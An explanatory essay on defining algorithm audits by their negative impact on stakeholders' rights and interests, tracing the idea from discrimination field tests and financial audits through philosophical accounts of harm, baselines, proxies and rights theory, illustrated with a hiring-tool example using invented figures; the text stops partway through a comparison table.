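# Defining algorithm audits by their subject: negative impacts on rights and interests, and what follows for audit practice

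## What an algorithm audit is and where the definition comes from

An algorithm audit is an examination of a computer system that makes or influences decisions, such as software that ranks job applicants, screens tenants or picks the next video in a feed. The auditor gathers evidence about how the system behaves and then judges that behaviour. Researchers, lawmakers and audit firms disagree about whether to judge it by a law, a technical standard or its effects on people. In January 2021, Brown, Davidovic and Hasan chose effects in *The algorithm audit*. Under their impact-based definition, the auditor assesses the harm that an algorithm does to people's rights and interests and identifies what causes it. Researchers still use this definition in 2026, though the three researchers who proposed it have since changed their own vocabulary.

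### Two older kinds of audit

Algorithm auditors borrowed the word "audit" from two practices that have little to do with each other.

One origin of the algorithm audit is the field experiment on discrimination. In *AI Auditing*, a university lecture from spring 2026, Head and Metaxa trace it to activists who began visiting housing providers in the 1940s to see whether they treated people of colour equally. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) places the rise of formal audit studies in the 1960s and 1970s, when new American laws prohibited racial discrimination in housing and employment but compliance varied. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2024) describes a typical study from the early 1970s. Pairs of observers, some white and some from an ethnic minority, visited 25 apartment houses with advertised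 vacancies, posing as couples looking for a home and telling the same backstory. White couples were told 80% of the time that apartments were available, while minority couples were told this less than half the time. Researchers have run the same test on employers by sending identical CVs under randomly assigned names and comparing the replies.

Because the testers differ in only one respect, a difference in the answers they get points to that respect as the reason, and nobody needs to know what the landlord was thinking. This makes the design attractive for software that outsiders cannot inspect. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) recounts that Sandvig and others proposed applying it to algorithms in 2014. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard had already done something similar. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) describes how Sweeney studied the advertisements that Google's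 AdSense service placed on search pages for 2,184 racially associated names. Ads suggesting an arrest record were far more likely to appear for Black-sounding names. The cause remained unclear. Google might have targeted the names deliberately, or users who searched for Black names might have clicked more often on sites that mentioned arrests.

The other ancestor is the financial audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes the auditor's main job as giving investors, lenders and regulators assurance about a company's accounts. The auditor checks that the financial statements are accurate and conform to accepted standards. If a company reports that its customers owe it ten million dollars, an auditor can inspect the invoices, ask customers to confirm their debts and redo the calculation. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík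 and colleagues, 2026) lists these techniques, along with watching procedures and questioning managers. It points out that they suit systems that change little; an approval procedure that works when the auditor checks it will probably keep working.

The two practices differ in almost everything else. Landlords don't agree to a rental test and often never learn that it happened, whereas a company hires its financial auditors and gives them access to its books. The rental tester looks for harm to someone, while the accountant looks for departures from a written standard. A company can keep flawless books while selling a harmful product. Much of the disagreement over algorithm audits seems to arise because some writers have rental tests in mind and others have financial audits in mind.

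### Systems, stakeholders, auditors and access

An algorithm in the narrow sense is a computation that takes in data and produces a score, a ranking or a decision. Auditors usually examine an algorithmic system, which also includes the data, the interface, the people who use the output and the decisions they make with it. Brown and colleagues use "algorithm" in this wider sense. Their example is a tool that scores the risk of a loan. Biased training data may make the scores unfair, but they thought the harm may depend even more on how a loan officer uses the score to decide on an application. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point with a joke borrowed from two statisticians. It is hard to build a biased coin, and an unfair toss usually comes from the way someone throws it, so an auditor who examined only the coin would find nothing wrong.

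A stakeholder is any person, group or organisation whose rights or interests the system could affect. For software that marks school essays, Brown and colleagues list the students, parents, teachers, school, vendor and regulator. They also include society at large, which they regard as a stakeholder in almost every case.

Evaluations also differ in who performs them and for whom. In a first-party evaluation, an organisation examines its own system. In a second-party evaluation, it pays a contractor to examine the system for it. In a third-party evaluation, an independent evaluator works on behalf of someone else, such as the public or a regulator. Usage varies a little. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues use "second-party" for evaluations by customers and business partners. Lam and colleagues allow an independent auditor to take a fee from the audited company if there are strict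 safeguards against conflicts of interest.

An auditor's access is separate from their independence, since a contractor may see everything and an independent researcher very little. With black-box access, an auditor can give the system inputs and observe its outputs, but cannot see its code, data or internal states. The rental test was in effect a black-box audit of landlords. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) explains that auditing the code itself typically requires secure access to the source code and the system's design. Social media companies rarely give outsiders that much access. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026), a study of advertising on TikTok, therefore infers what the platform's recommender does from how it responds to controlled behaviour. The study uses sock puppets, which are automated accounts that act as users and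 record what the platform shows them.

### The definition of 2021

Brown worked in physics and astronomy at the University of Iowa, Davidovic and Hasan worked in philosophy, and all three also belonged to BABL AI, a company that assesses algorithms for clients. When they wrote, by their account, nearly every research organisation concerned with AI ethics was calling for audits, and the US Congress was considering a bill that proposed impact assessments for automated decisions. It was much less clear how anyone should carry out such an audit. Brown and colleagues complained that existing proposals were either too abstract to put into practice without further guidance, or confined to technical notions of fairness, bias or transparency that left out the variety of stakeholders and the social setting. In *The Algorithm Audit*, a blog post about the article, Brown (2021) added that auditors who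 improvise their methods without a common framework might miss harms.

The article defines an ethical algorithm audit as an assessment of an algorithm's "negative impact on the rights and interests of stakeholders". The definition also includes identifying the "situations and/or features of the algorithm" that produce this impact.

The definition therefore has four parts, which the loan tool can illustrate. First, the auditor makes an assessment by collecting data on how the tool behaves in a particular bank and judging it on that basis. Second, the auditor assesses negative impact, so an error rate matters only to the extent that the errors leave someone worse off or infringe a right. Third, the impact must be on the rights and interests of stakeholders, so the auditor has to work out who they are and what they have at stake. Fourth, the auditor identifies the situations and/or features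 behind the impact, which might be unrepresentative training data or a habit among loan officers of treating the score as final. This last part goes beyond the classic field experiment. Sweeney's test revealed a disparity in the advertisements but didn't identify its source, so it would be only a partial audit under the 2021 definition.

The authors foresaw three uses:

- Regulators could check an algorithm against legal standards or internal policies, for instance a bank's lending algorithm against the standards of the Federal Housing Administration.
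- Vendors and buyers could find and reduce ethical and reputational risks.
- Members of the public and other stakeholders could obtain a general ethical assessment to guide how they vote, where they invest or which companies they deal with.

The regulatory use shows that Brown and colleagues expected one instrument to assess both harm and legal compliance. An early summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute presented the definition as an account of what regulators mainly want to know. Brown and colleagues called their proposal a sketch, and most of their article concerns the scoring method they built on the definition.

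### How the wording changed

Two later texts contain similar versions of the 2021 sentence. *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* (Hasan, Brown and colleagues), which the original authors wrote with two more colleagues, reworks the sentence and draws on four years of work for clients. The other version is in the TikTok study.

| | Brown and colleagues | Hasan and colleagues | Solarova and colleagues |
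|---|---|---|---|
| Term defined | Ethical algorithm audit | Ethical risk assessment | Algorithmic audit |
| Object | The algorithm's negative impact | The risk that its use has a negative impact | Negative impacts that systems may have |
| Manner | Unspecified | Unspecified | Systematic |
| Standing of the definition | "In line with literature" | The authors' own usage | "Commonly defined" |

Dropping "ethical" makes the largest difference. In 2021 the adjective distinguished one sort of audit from others, such as a security audit or a check of paperwork against a statute. Without it, the definition covers every algorithmic audit, so someone who checks the paperwork and never looks for harm has not performed one. The 2021 article had already moved partly in this direction. It described audits in the literature, without the word "ethical", as typically collecting data on an algorithm's behaviour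 to see whether it damages people's interests or rights.

The 2021 article's authors later changed how they use "audit". Hasan and colleagues use the word in a sense close to the financial one, for an independent evaluation that applies transparent rules or laws and serves someone other than the organisation under examination. They apply their earlier definition, with "risk" inserted, to the ethical risk assessment, which an organisation's own staff or a contractor carries out as a service to that organisation. Lam and colleagues, who include all three of the 2021 article's authors, also distinguish audits from risk and impact assessments. This change does not make the 2021 usage wrong, but the later work cannot be cited in support of it.

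Adding "systematic" is a smaller change. It excludes a single complaint or viral screenshot, which might reveal a real harm but doesn't come from a planned procedure. Brown and colleagues would probably accept this change, since they wrote that a genuine audit should provide a "consistent and repeatable assessment".

The words "may have" shift the definition from harm that occurs towards harm that could occur. An auditor can then report on a system before anyone uses it, or show that a platform exposes people to a danger without tracing an injury to a particular person. But such a finding is weaker, because showing that a lending tool could disadvantage some applicants takes less evidence than showing that it did. The new wording also fits the 2021 method better than the stricter 2021 definition did, because that method already flags areas of "potential negative impact" and counts anyone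 the system could affect as a stakeholder.

### Is the definition common?

Solarova and colleagues cite only one source for "commonly defined". *Beyond the Checkbox*, published two months before the TikTok study, repeats the 2021 sentence word for word, but it comes from the same institute in Bratislava and shares three authors with the TikTok study. No other use of the definition from 2025 or 2026 is known.

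Other papers from those years word the definition differently. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), on software that interprets DNA evidence, uses a definition by Birhane and others, in which the auditor independently evaluates a target against "articulated expectations" for accountability. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as an independent evaluation against predefined standards, and *Data Patching* (2026) refers to claims, standards or expectations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) follows the older line of experiments on discrimination. Nandi's *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance* (2025) comes closest to the 2021 idea. It describes an audit as an investigation against "existing regulations and known harms", though known harms are narrower than any harm the auditor may find. Urman and colleagues instead called a definition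 by Mittelstadt "commonly used", and it covers an algorithm's functionality as well as its impact.

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, and kept 58. They found the terminology ambiguous and declined to prescribe what an AI audit should mean. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* had reported in 2022 that there was no settled understanding of AI audits.

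Researchers often cite the 2021 article for something other than its definition, as two 2022 papers on hiring software do. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* cites the article's advice to let stakeholder interests determine an audit's scope, while *A Silicon Valley love triangle* criticises the article's metrics as a limited guide to a system's historical and social context.

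Calling the definition "common" therefore overstates how widely its wording is used and, to a lesser extent, how widely the idea behind it is shared. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of earlier audits, defined an audit as an empirical study that looks for "potential problematic behavior" in a public algorithmic system, and many auditors would say that describes their work. Brown, Davidovic and Hasan require more of the auditor, who has to say whose rights or interests suffer and what in the system or its use is responsible.

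## What counts as a negative impact

A negative impact is a change for the worse in someone's interests, or an infringement of one of their rights. Hasan and colleagues include injury to body or mind, loss of property and damage to trust, and call all of these "harm", a broader use of the word than some philosophers accept. Judging that a change is for the worse requires a baseline, a second situation to compare it with. Brown and colleagues did not name one in 2021, but came closest in a list of questions about context, which includes what harms result from the human decisions that the algorithm supports or replaces. An auditor who adopts their definition therefore has to choose a baseline, and the choice can reverse the finding.

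### Harm as a comparison

The simplest baseline is people's situation before the system was used. On this view, a system harms people if it leaves them worse off. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, repeats a counterexample from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. A doctor gives a dying patient in growing pain a treatment that causes some suffering, but less than the illness would have caused. The patient ends up worse off than before, yet the doctor has plainly helped.

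Many philosophers therefore use the counterfactual comparative account, which compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened. In Hanna's formulation in *Harm* (2015), an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if that person would have been better off in the closest possible world without the event. The closest possible world is the one that differs least from ours, apart from the event's absence.

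Impact assessors in other fields already reason this way. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes how an environmental assessor estimates the pollution in a body of water with and without a project, and compares the two. Nobody can observe the world without the project, so the paper treats the comparison as a thought experiment as much as an empirical exercise.

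The account has well-known difficulties, and each has a counterpart in auditing:

- Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no overall harm. Hanna accepts this, but holds that the heart attack was still harmful in one respect (philosophers say "pro tanto"). A loan tool raises the same puzzle when it refuses an applicant whom the loan officer would also have refused.
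- Batman keeps a set of golf clubs that he had meant to give to Robin. Robin would have been better off with them, but many philosophers deny that Batman harmed him. Hanna thinks that he did, slightly, if he would otherwise have handed them over. An auditor faces this question when a system withholds a discount that nobody was owed.
- A violent basketball coach chokes someone. Without his anger-management classes he would have done something worse, so the account makes the choking a benefit. A company could defend a bad tool in the same way, by pointing out that it would otherwise have bought a worse one.

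Norcross concludes that an act harms someone only relative to an alternative, and that the conversation determines which alternative is meant. Eggleston objects that a speaker could then correctly call an act harmful one day and correctly deny it the next, without any new facts. This objection matters less for an auditor, who can state the alternative in the report.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, make the choice explicit by adding a default, a level of well-being against which to judge the outcome. An event harms someone only if it causes an outcome that is below the default and worse than an alternative outcome. Robin's default does not normally include golf clubs, but it might if he were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season.

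In a medical example from Beckers and colleagues, a hospital uses software that reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors do, but the software misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this death with the diagnosis a human would probably have made. The hospital replies that using the software is the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy should count. Beckers and colleagues show that the two sides disagree about the default, meaning the outcome with which the death should be compared, but they do not settle which default is right.

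In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) use a default action or policy instead of a default level of well-being. Beckers and colleagues object with a counterexample in which a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare, severe reaction to it. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. Likewise, an auditor who took standard industry practice as the default action could never find harm in a system that followed it.

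### Four baselines for one hiring tool

Suppose an employer screens applications to decide whom to interview. The figures here are invented. The applicants include 1,000 qualified people, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. A wrongful rejection is a qualified person turned away without an interview. Human recruiters used to reject 30% of the qualified people in each group. A new tool rejects 20% in group A and 40% in group B. The vendor also sells a retrained version at the same price, which would reject 22% in group A and 25% in group B. With no screening at all, the employer would draw lots for interviews and miss half of the qualified people in each group.

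| Baseline | Wrongful rejections under the baseline (A, B, total) | Change with the new tool (A, B, total) |
|---|---|---|
| No system (lottery) | 400, 100, 500 | −240, −20, −260 |
| Human recruiters | 240, 60, 300 | −80, +20, −60 |
| Best available alternative (retrained tool) | 176, 50, 226 | −16, +30, +14 |
| Error-free system | 0, 0, 0 | +160, +80, +240 |

Compared with the lottery, the tool helps both groups. Compared with the recruiters, it helps applicants as a whole but hurts group B. The retrained version would have been better overall and much better for group B. Compared with an error-free system, every mistake the tool makes counts as a negative impact, and so would every mistake a recruiter makes.

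The right baseline depends on the decision the audit is meant to inform. An employer considering a return to recruiters needs the second row, and one considering replacing the tool needs the third. The error-free row can help find people who may deserve a second look, but it cannot show that the tool made anyone worse off, because nobody could have offered them a perfect process. It is often unclear what "no system" would mean, which is why the example needed a lottery. That baseline makes more sense for a video feed, which did not take over a task from human officials.

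Another of Norcross's cases gives a reason to always include the best available alternative. A visitor takes over a machine that is about to torture someone. Button 0 would prevent all the suffering, and button 99 would reduce it slightly. She presses 99, which helps the victim compared with doing nothing. Norcross thinks she has obviously harmed the victim, since she could have pressed 0, but Eggleston disagrees. A vendor who supplies the original tool when the retrained one costs the same is in a similar position. Whether or not "harm" is the right word, the 30 additional rejections in group B were avoidable, and the employer would want to know about them.

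The counterfactual account is about whether a particular person is worse off, which the table's group totals don't show. The tool and the recruiters may have rejected different people. If the recruiters would have passed all 80 qualified applicants in group B whom the tool rejected, they are all worse off, even though the total rose by only 20. In group A, where the total fell, as many as 160 people could be worse off. An auditor can find out who is worse off only by having recruiters judge the same applications without seeing the tool's answers.

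Even the total for the recruiters may be hard to obtain, since employers seldom learn how the people they rejected would have performed. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency, says that AI systems meant to support or replace human work need some human baseline. It adds that such baselines are hard to systematise because AI systems do different tasks from humans and perform tasks differently.

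### The nearest AI-free alternative

In their work for clients, Hasan and colleagues use the "closest relevant AI-free alternative" as a baseline. They estimate the risk of each type of harm, as its magnitude times its likelihood, for both the system and the alternative. In their example, if an autonomous vehicle hits pedestrians much less often than human drivers do, physical harm is a comparatively less significant risk of using it.

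They add an exception. If the remaining collisions fall disproportionately on people of colour, or on particular neighbourhoods, in a way that collisions with ordinary cars do not, the assessor should still treat the harm as significant. They use "harm" broadly, to cover unfair and discriminatory treatment as well as injury, so the vehicle might reduce injuries and still cause harm by introducing a new unfairness.

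The exception is most controversial when everyone gains. Suppose, again with invented figures, that human drivers hit ten pedestrians a year in each of two similar neighbourhoods, and that autonomous cars hit two in one and six in the other. Both neighbourhoods are safer, so neither is harmed under a strict counterfactual comparison of injuries. A critic could add that letting the cars hit six people in both would remove the inequality, but would injure four more people and help nobody. Hasan and colleagues need not recommend that, because they treat the inequality as a reason to give the problem priority. If the cause is a vision system that fails to recognise some pedestrians, an engineer may be able to repair it without making anyone less safe.

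Their method uses more than one baseline. They ask whether the client could alter or remove the feature behind a risk without compromising the system's purpose, which amounts to comparing the system with a better version of itself. They also say that a high overall rate of false rejections by a hiring tool might be concerning because it unfairly blocks qualified people, and they don't mention how human recruiters would have done. Comparing a system only with the AI-free alternative would be too lenient wherever the old practice was poor, because a tool slightly less discriminatory than a very discriminatory manager would pass.

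### Harm that has happened, is likely or is possible

The evidence that an auditor needs depends on which of these the audit is supposed to establish.

To show that harm has happened, the auditor needs records of people who fared badly and reason to think they would have fared better under the baseline. For the hiring tool, these could be the rejected applications and the recruiters' blind judgements of them. Sweeney's study of search advertisements did not show that harm had happened, because a count of ads cannot show whether an employer saw one and turned somebody down.

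To show that harm is likely, the auditor needs to measure how often it occurs in conditions close to real use and estimate how many people the system will affect. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, by Watkins, Moss and colleagues, notes that assessments made before deployment draw on existing information, such as earlier use cases and measurements in test environments. NIST cautions that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in operation, and that some risks are latent at first and grow as a system changes. For example, a test on last year's applications for accounting jobs is decent evidence of how a system will treat this year's accounting applicants, but poor evidence of how it will treat applicants for nursing jobs.

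A harm counts as possible if the system could credibly cause it, and no estimate of how often it will occur is needed. For instance, a leak of the employer's database could reveal applicants' disabilities. Hasan and colleagues first collect as many possible harms as they can from research, press reports and conversations with stakeholders. They rank them only afterwards, to avoid discarding anything important too early, and they expect to set many aside as trivial or extremely unlikely.

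OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) distinguishes "AI incidents", which are actual harms, from "AI hazards", which are potential dangers. TeachBHR's *Human Rights Due Diligence*, written for business teachers, explains that human rights standards call for remediation of actual impacts and prevention of potential ones. If an auditor describes 80 past rejections as a "risk of unfair rejection", the employer may fix the tool and never contact the 80 people.

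### Measures that stand in for harms

So far, the harm has been a wrongful rejection. Strictly, the harm is what follows from the rejection, such as lost income or months of discouragement. An auditor can count wrongful rejections, but the count does not distinguish an applicant who gets another offer the next morning from one who loses a home.

Metcalf and colleagues build their argument on this gap. They define harms as what people experience, and "impacts" as constructs that institutions agree to use as proxies for harms. An environmental assessor, for example, measures changes to water, soil and air in order to protect people from illness and spoiled crops, but does not measure the illness or crop damage itself. Impacts are constructed in the sense that people chose what to measure, though they are still real. Those with the least power over that choice are often the ones whose suffering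 is not measured.

The starkest example from Metcalf and colleagues is a 2018 assessment of Facebook's effects on human rights in Myanmar, which the company worked on with a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility. The consultants found "actual impact" on the right to security, among others, and wrote in one entry that accounts inciting violence "may not be identified and removed". Metcalf and colleagues say the report did not mention the refugee crisis in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, although critics accused Facebook of a key role in the conflict. The consultants had followed the international guidelines faithfully, but those guidelines concern the condition of rights in a country, which consultants can describe without describing what happened to anyone.

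A proxy can also reproduce past injustice. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. As proxies for abuse, the software predicts whether someone will report the child again if the county does not investigate, and whether the county will place the child in foster care if it does. Metcalf and colleagues cite Virginia Eubanks, who argued that this definition of maltreatment introduces more racial bias than anything else in the system, because it uses an unfair system's past decisions to predict what that system will do next. The hiring example has the same weakness. If "qualified" means "similar to people the recruiters hired", rejecting good applicants of a kind the recruiters always overlooked will count as correct.

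An auditor who reports an impact should name both the measure and the harm it stands for, and give the evidence that connects them. Interviews with rejected applicants could supply some of that evidence. The auditor should also not treat a good score as proof that no harm occurred. Metcalf and colleagues give the example of lead exposure, which turned out to affect children's cognition and behaviour at levels regulators had once permitted.

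Metcalf and colleagues also identify a problem that remains whatever measure is chosen, which they call the assessor's regress. An assessment is adequate if it detects the harms that the system may cause, but discovering those harms requires an assessment. They propose seeking agreement among regulators, companies, independent investigators and affected communities, within a body that can demand changes. Such agreement can settle when it is reasonable to stop looking for harms, but it cannot show that none remain, and they concede that certainty about this is unattainable.

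### Leaving out the benefits

Brown and colleagues wrote that they limited their definition to negative impacts because regulators mainly want to identify and limit those impacts, and because negative impacts are more directly connected to risk management. The second reason is sound within limits, since a company assessing its exposure to lawsuits has little use for information about an algorithm's benefits.

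The first reason is a factual claim about regulators, and it has exceptions. In 2025 OMB, the US president's budget office, directed federal agencies to adopt minimum risk practices for AI that could have significant effects on the public. The National Law Review reports that agencies must test for potential benefits as well as risks before deployment and evaluate the expected benefit in their impact assessments. NIST likewise describes impacts as positive, negative or both.

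A deeper objection is that nobody can judge a harm without knowing what it achieved. Hanna uses life-saving surgery, which wounds the patient, to distinguish harm in one respect from harm overall. An audit that recorded only the wound would be accurate, but it would mislead anyone deciding whether to have the operation. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, because it would otherwise hit a stationary car and injure him more severely. The manufacturer can say that the car justifiably harmed Bob. Bob replies that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. They cannot resolve their disagreement without discussing the injury that the car prevented.

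Hasan and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the 2021 definition, later wrote that positive impacts "should not be completely ignored", though their assessments still concentrate on negative ones. They think significant improvements in patient care or travellers' safety could justify modest invasions of privacy.

Audits could never have excluded benefits completely, because an auditor who compares the hiring tool with the recruiters already counts one, the 80 fewer wrongful rejections in group A. Whether to subtract that benefit from the harm to group B remains open. Subtracting makes sense, at least for interests, when the harm and the benefit fall on the same person, as in surgery. When they fall on different people, subtracting produces a net improvement of 60 and hides the 20 additional rejections in group B. This seems the best argument for the 2021 restriction, although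 Brown and colleagues did not make it. It is a reason to keep the harm as a separate finding, but not to withhold the benefits from an employer or regulator who has to decide whether the harm is worth accepting.

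## Which rights and interests count, and whose

An auditor who has chosen a baseline can say whether a system leaves someone worse off. Under the impact-based definition, being worse off matters only if the person is a stakeholder and has lost something that counts as a right or an interest. Brown and colleagues defined "stakeholder" but not "right" or "interest", so an auditor has to look for the meaning of those two words in philosophy and law.

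### Interests and rights

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Joel Feinberg holds that people have an interest in something if they have a stake in it, meaning they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Some interests, which he calls welfare interests, are in things that nearly every plan requires, such as health and enough money. People can have these interests without wanting the things themselves. Other interests come from long-range goals, such as raising a family or writing a book. Wanting something is not enough to give a person an interest in it. A football fan who hasn't placed a bet may long for a victory, but usually loses only a good mood if the team is beaten. By this test, a job applicant has a stake in an employer's decision, while someone mildly irritated by a recommended video probably has no stake in the recommendation.

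Feinberg assumes that a person suffers harm when someone invades one of these interests. In his later work on criminal law, he narrowed harm to wrongful setbacks, which both damage an interest and violate a right.

A right, in the sense that matters most to auditors, is a claim that someone else has a duty to respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the example of an employee's right to wages, which exists because the employer owes the employee a duty to pay. Interests don't always create such duties. You may have a large stake in your spouse's winning lottery ticket, but the lottery owes the money to your spouse.

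Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, derives rights from interests. On his account, a person has a right if some aspect of their well-being is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason to hold others to be under a duty. The main rival is the will theory, on which a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. For example, a computer's owner can permit or forbid you to use it, and on the will theory this control makes ownership a right.

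Each theory has trouble explaining some familiar rights. The will theory cannot explain a right that nobody may waive, such as the right not to be enslaved, and it gives no rights to infants, who cannot exercise control. That would be an odd result for an audit of the child-abuse software in Allegheny County. Raz's theory has trouble with rights that seem to serve someone other than the holder. Parents, for example, may have a right to child benefit even though it is paid for the child's sake. If software wrongly stops the payments, an auditor could overlook the parents' claim by looking only for damaged interests, or the harm to the child by looking only for infringed rights.

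Rights can also be moral, resting on moral reasons, or legal, coming from a society's laws. Hasan and colleagues count infringements of moral rights "whether or not they are enshrined in law". Raz gives a reason to do so, because he argues that no closed list of duties corresponds to a right. For example, he thinks that the large bureaucracies of modern states give governments a new duty, under the old right to political participation, to publish their plans before deciding. He regarded this as a moral duty that English law did not yet impose. New software could likewise create duties under old rights before any legislature acts, and an auditor who checked only existing law would miss them.

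### Three cases

Suppose a hiring tool rejects an applicant who lacks a necessary qualification, and applies the same standard to everyone. The rejection harms the applicant's interests, because they lose a chance of an income, at least compared with a lottery for the job. But it doesn't infringe their rights, because the employer owed them fair consideration, not the job.

The second case is the reverse. A press release by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), describes how Austria's postal company used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings. The company linked one citizen to a party without his consent but did not share the result. He claimed €1,000 for upset, loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure. The court held that infringing the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not by itself entitle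 anyone to compensation. A claimant must also show that the infringement caused damage, though the damage need not be serious.

This man at least found out about his profile. A citizen who never did would not even have been upset, and it is hard to name anything that citizen lost. The will theory easily explains why the profiling still infringed a right, since the company made a decision that was the citizen's to make. Raz can explain it too, because he allows some rights to derive from broader ones. His right to walk on his hands, for example, follows from his general right to liberty, which rests on his interest in being free to do as he wishes, whether or not he benefits from walking on his hands. A right against secret profiling could likewise follow from a general interest in privacy, even if a particular profile does its subject no harm.

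Losing control over one's data is arguably already a setback, so the second case also contains a damaged interest. According to SCC Online (2026), the court in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) accepted that loss of control can be damage, but only if the person shows that they actually suffered it and that their own conduct was not the determining cause. The person must therefore still establish the infringement and the loss separately.

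The third case is a discriminatory score that never changes a decision. A loan tool might give Hispanic applicants lower scores than equally reliable applicants from other groups, while everyone still clears the threshold for a loan and nobody loses money. The tool infringes the Hispanic applicants' rights if they are entitled to assessment by the same rules as everyone else, but not if they are entitled only to non-discriminatory decisions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* favours the stricter standard. The thesis describes models in which a bias for a group on one feature offsets a bias against it on another, and argues that such models treat people unequally even when the groups' results match.

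The closest real dispute is the US Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), though it involved careless name matching rather than a biased score. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, compared customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and added an alert to the file of anyone whose name matched. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of such an alert, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people. During the period at issue, TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses, while the alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in its files. The court held, five to four, that only the 1,853 had suffered the concrete harm needed to sue for damages over the inaccurate files.

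Neither court's ruling binds an auditor. The judges were deciding who may sue or receive money, a narrower question than whether a company did wrong or should change its software. The American court accepted that a risk of future harm, if imminent and substantial enough, can justify an order to prevent it. An audit often has the same purpose. The lender in the third case might raise its threshold next year, so its auditor should warn it about the scores now.

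The phrase "rights and interests" in the 2021 definition should be read as "rights or interests". Brown, Davidovic and Hasan evidently did not intend to require damage to both, since they write of "interests (or rights)" elsewhere in the same article, and Hasan and colleagues define harm as an impact on either. If both were required, the definition would exclude the fair rejection and the undiscovered profile, and would cover little more than the wrongful setbacks in Feinberg's later work.

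This reading makes an audit very broad. If 1,000 people apply for one job, 999 suffer a setback however fairly the employer chooses. Recruiters whom the software replaces may lose work, and rival vendors lose a sale. Brown and colleagues ask the auditor to list every interest that might plausibly be affected, whereas Hasan and colleagues speak of "central" interests and rank the harms afterwards. Feinberg's requirement of a stake excludes some trivial complaints, but not the losses of the 999 applicants. An auditor can keep the report usable by separating infringements of rights, which may call for redress, from losses that any fair selection would have caused.

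### Who is a stakeholder?

Brown and colleagues count parents and even the vendor as stakeholders in essay-marking software, which raises the question of who else counts.

Feinberg offers a principled reason to include parents. One person can have a stake in another's well-being, either by depending on that person's help or by caring about them so deeply and steadily that their welfare becomes a goal in itself. Someone who maims a child therefore also harms a loving parent, but not a stranger who feels sorry for the child. By the same reasoning, parents are stakeholders in the marking of their children's essays, while a newspaper reader who finds the software distasteful is not, at least on that ground.

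Organisations can also be stakeholders. Raz allows that "artificial persons" such as corporations have rights. This doesn't make a vendor's profits as important as a student's education. Hasan and colleagues expect the people on whom an organisation uses the software to face the greatest risk, and the risks to vendors and others to follow largely from that. But they warn assessors not to assume this in advance.

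The auditor cannot always complete the list of affected people and interests at the start. Hasan and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle whose software is poor at recognising smaller bodies. An engineer who discovers this fault also discovers that children are at particular risk.

The 2021 article divides broad categories into subgroups, such as students of colour, Hispanic loan applicants and passport users who wear a hijab. People in the same category can fare very differently with the same software, and an average hides these differences. For example, essay-marking software that is accurate for 95% of students but consistently gives the other 5% marks that are too low because of their dialect will look accurate overall.

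Dividing categories into smaller subgroups makes statistical estimates less precise. If a tool rejects half of the 2,000 applicants in a subgroup, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points. With 20 applicants it is about 22 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* reports that standard fairness measures often flag disparities in small subgroups that are essentially noise. The thesis proposes different tests for large and small samples, and a stated limit below which the data cannot reveal a disparity. An auditor who reaches that limit should report that there is too little data to tell, and could interview members of the subgroup instead.

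Some harms fall on a group as a whole. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) quotes a participant in an earlier study about an image search for "thug" that returned mostly pictures of Black men. The participant thought that this damaged the whole Black community, including people who never saw the results. Harms to society are more diffuse. Shelby and colleagues note that people often feel them indirectly and that they need not arise from any single incident. Society is not a person or a corporation, so it does not fit well into Raz's account of who can hold rights, but we naturally speak of its interest in fair elections or clean water. In practice, an auditor may struggle to measure harms to society. One recommender system, for example, may add only slightly to political polarisation, and an audit of that system alone may be unable to measure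 its share.

### Two lists compared

Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorted the harms they found into a taxonomy of five categories and 20 subtypes. Brown and colleagues expected the auditor to compile a list of interests for each context, so they did not publish a full one. Their examples include privacy, autonomy and non-discrimination.

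| Category in Shelby and colleagues | What it includes | Closest interest named by Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping, demeaning or erasing social groups | Non-discrimination, in part |
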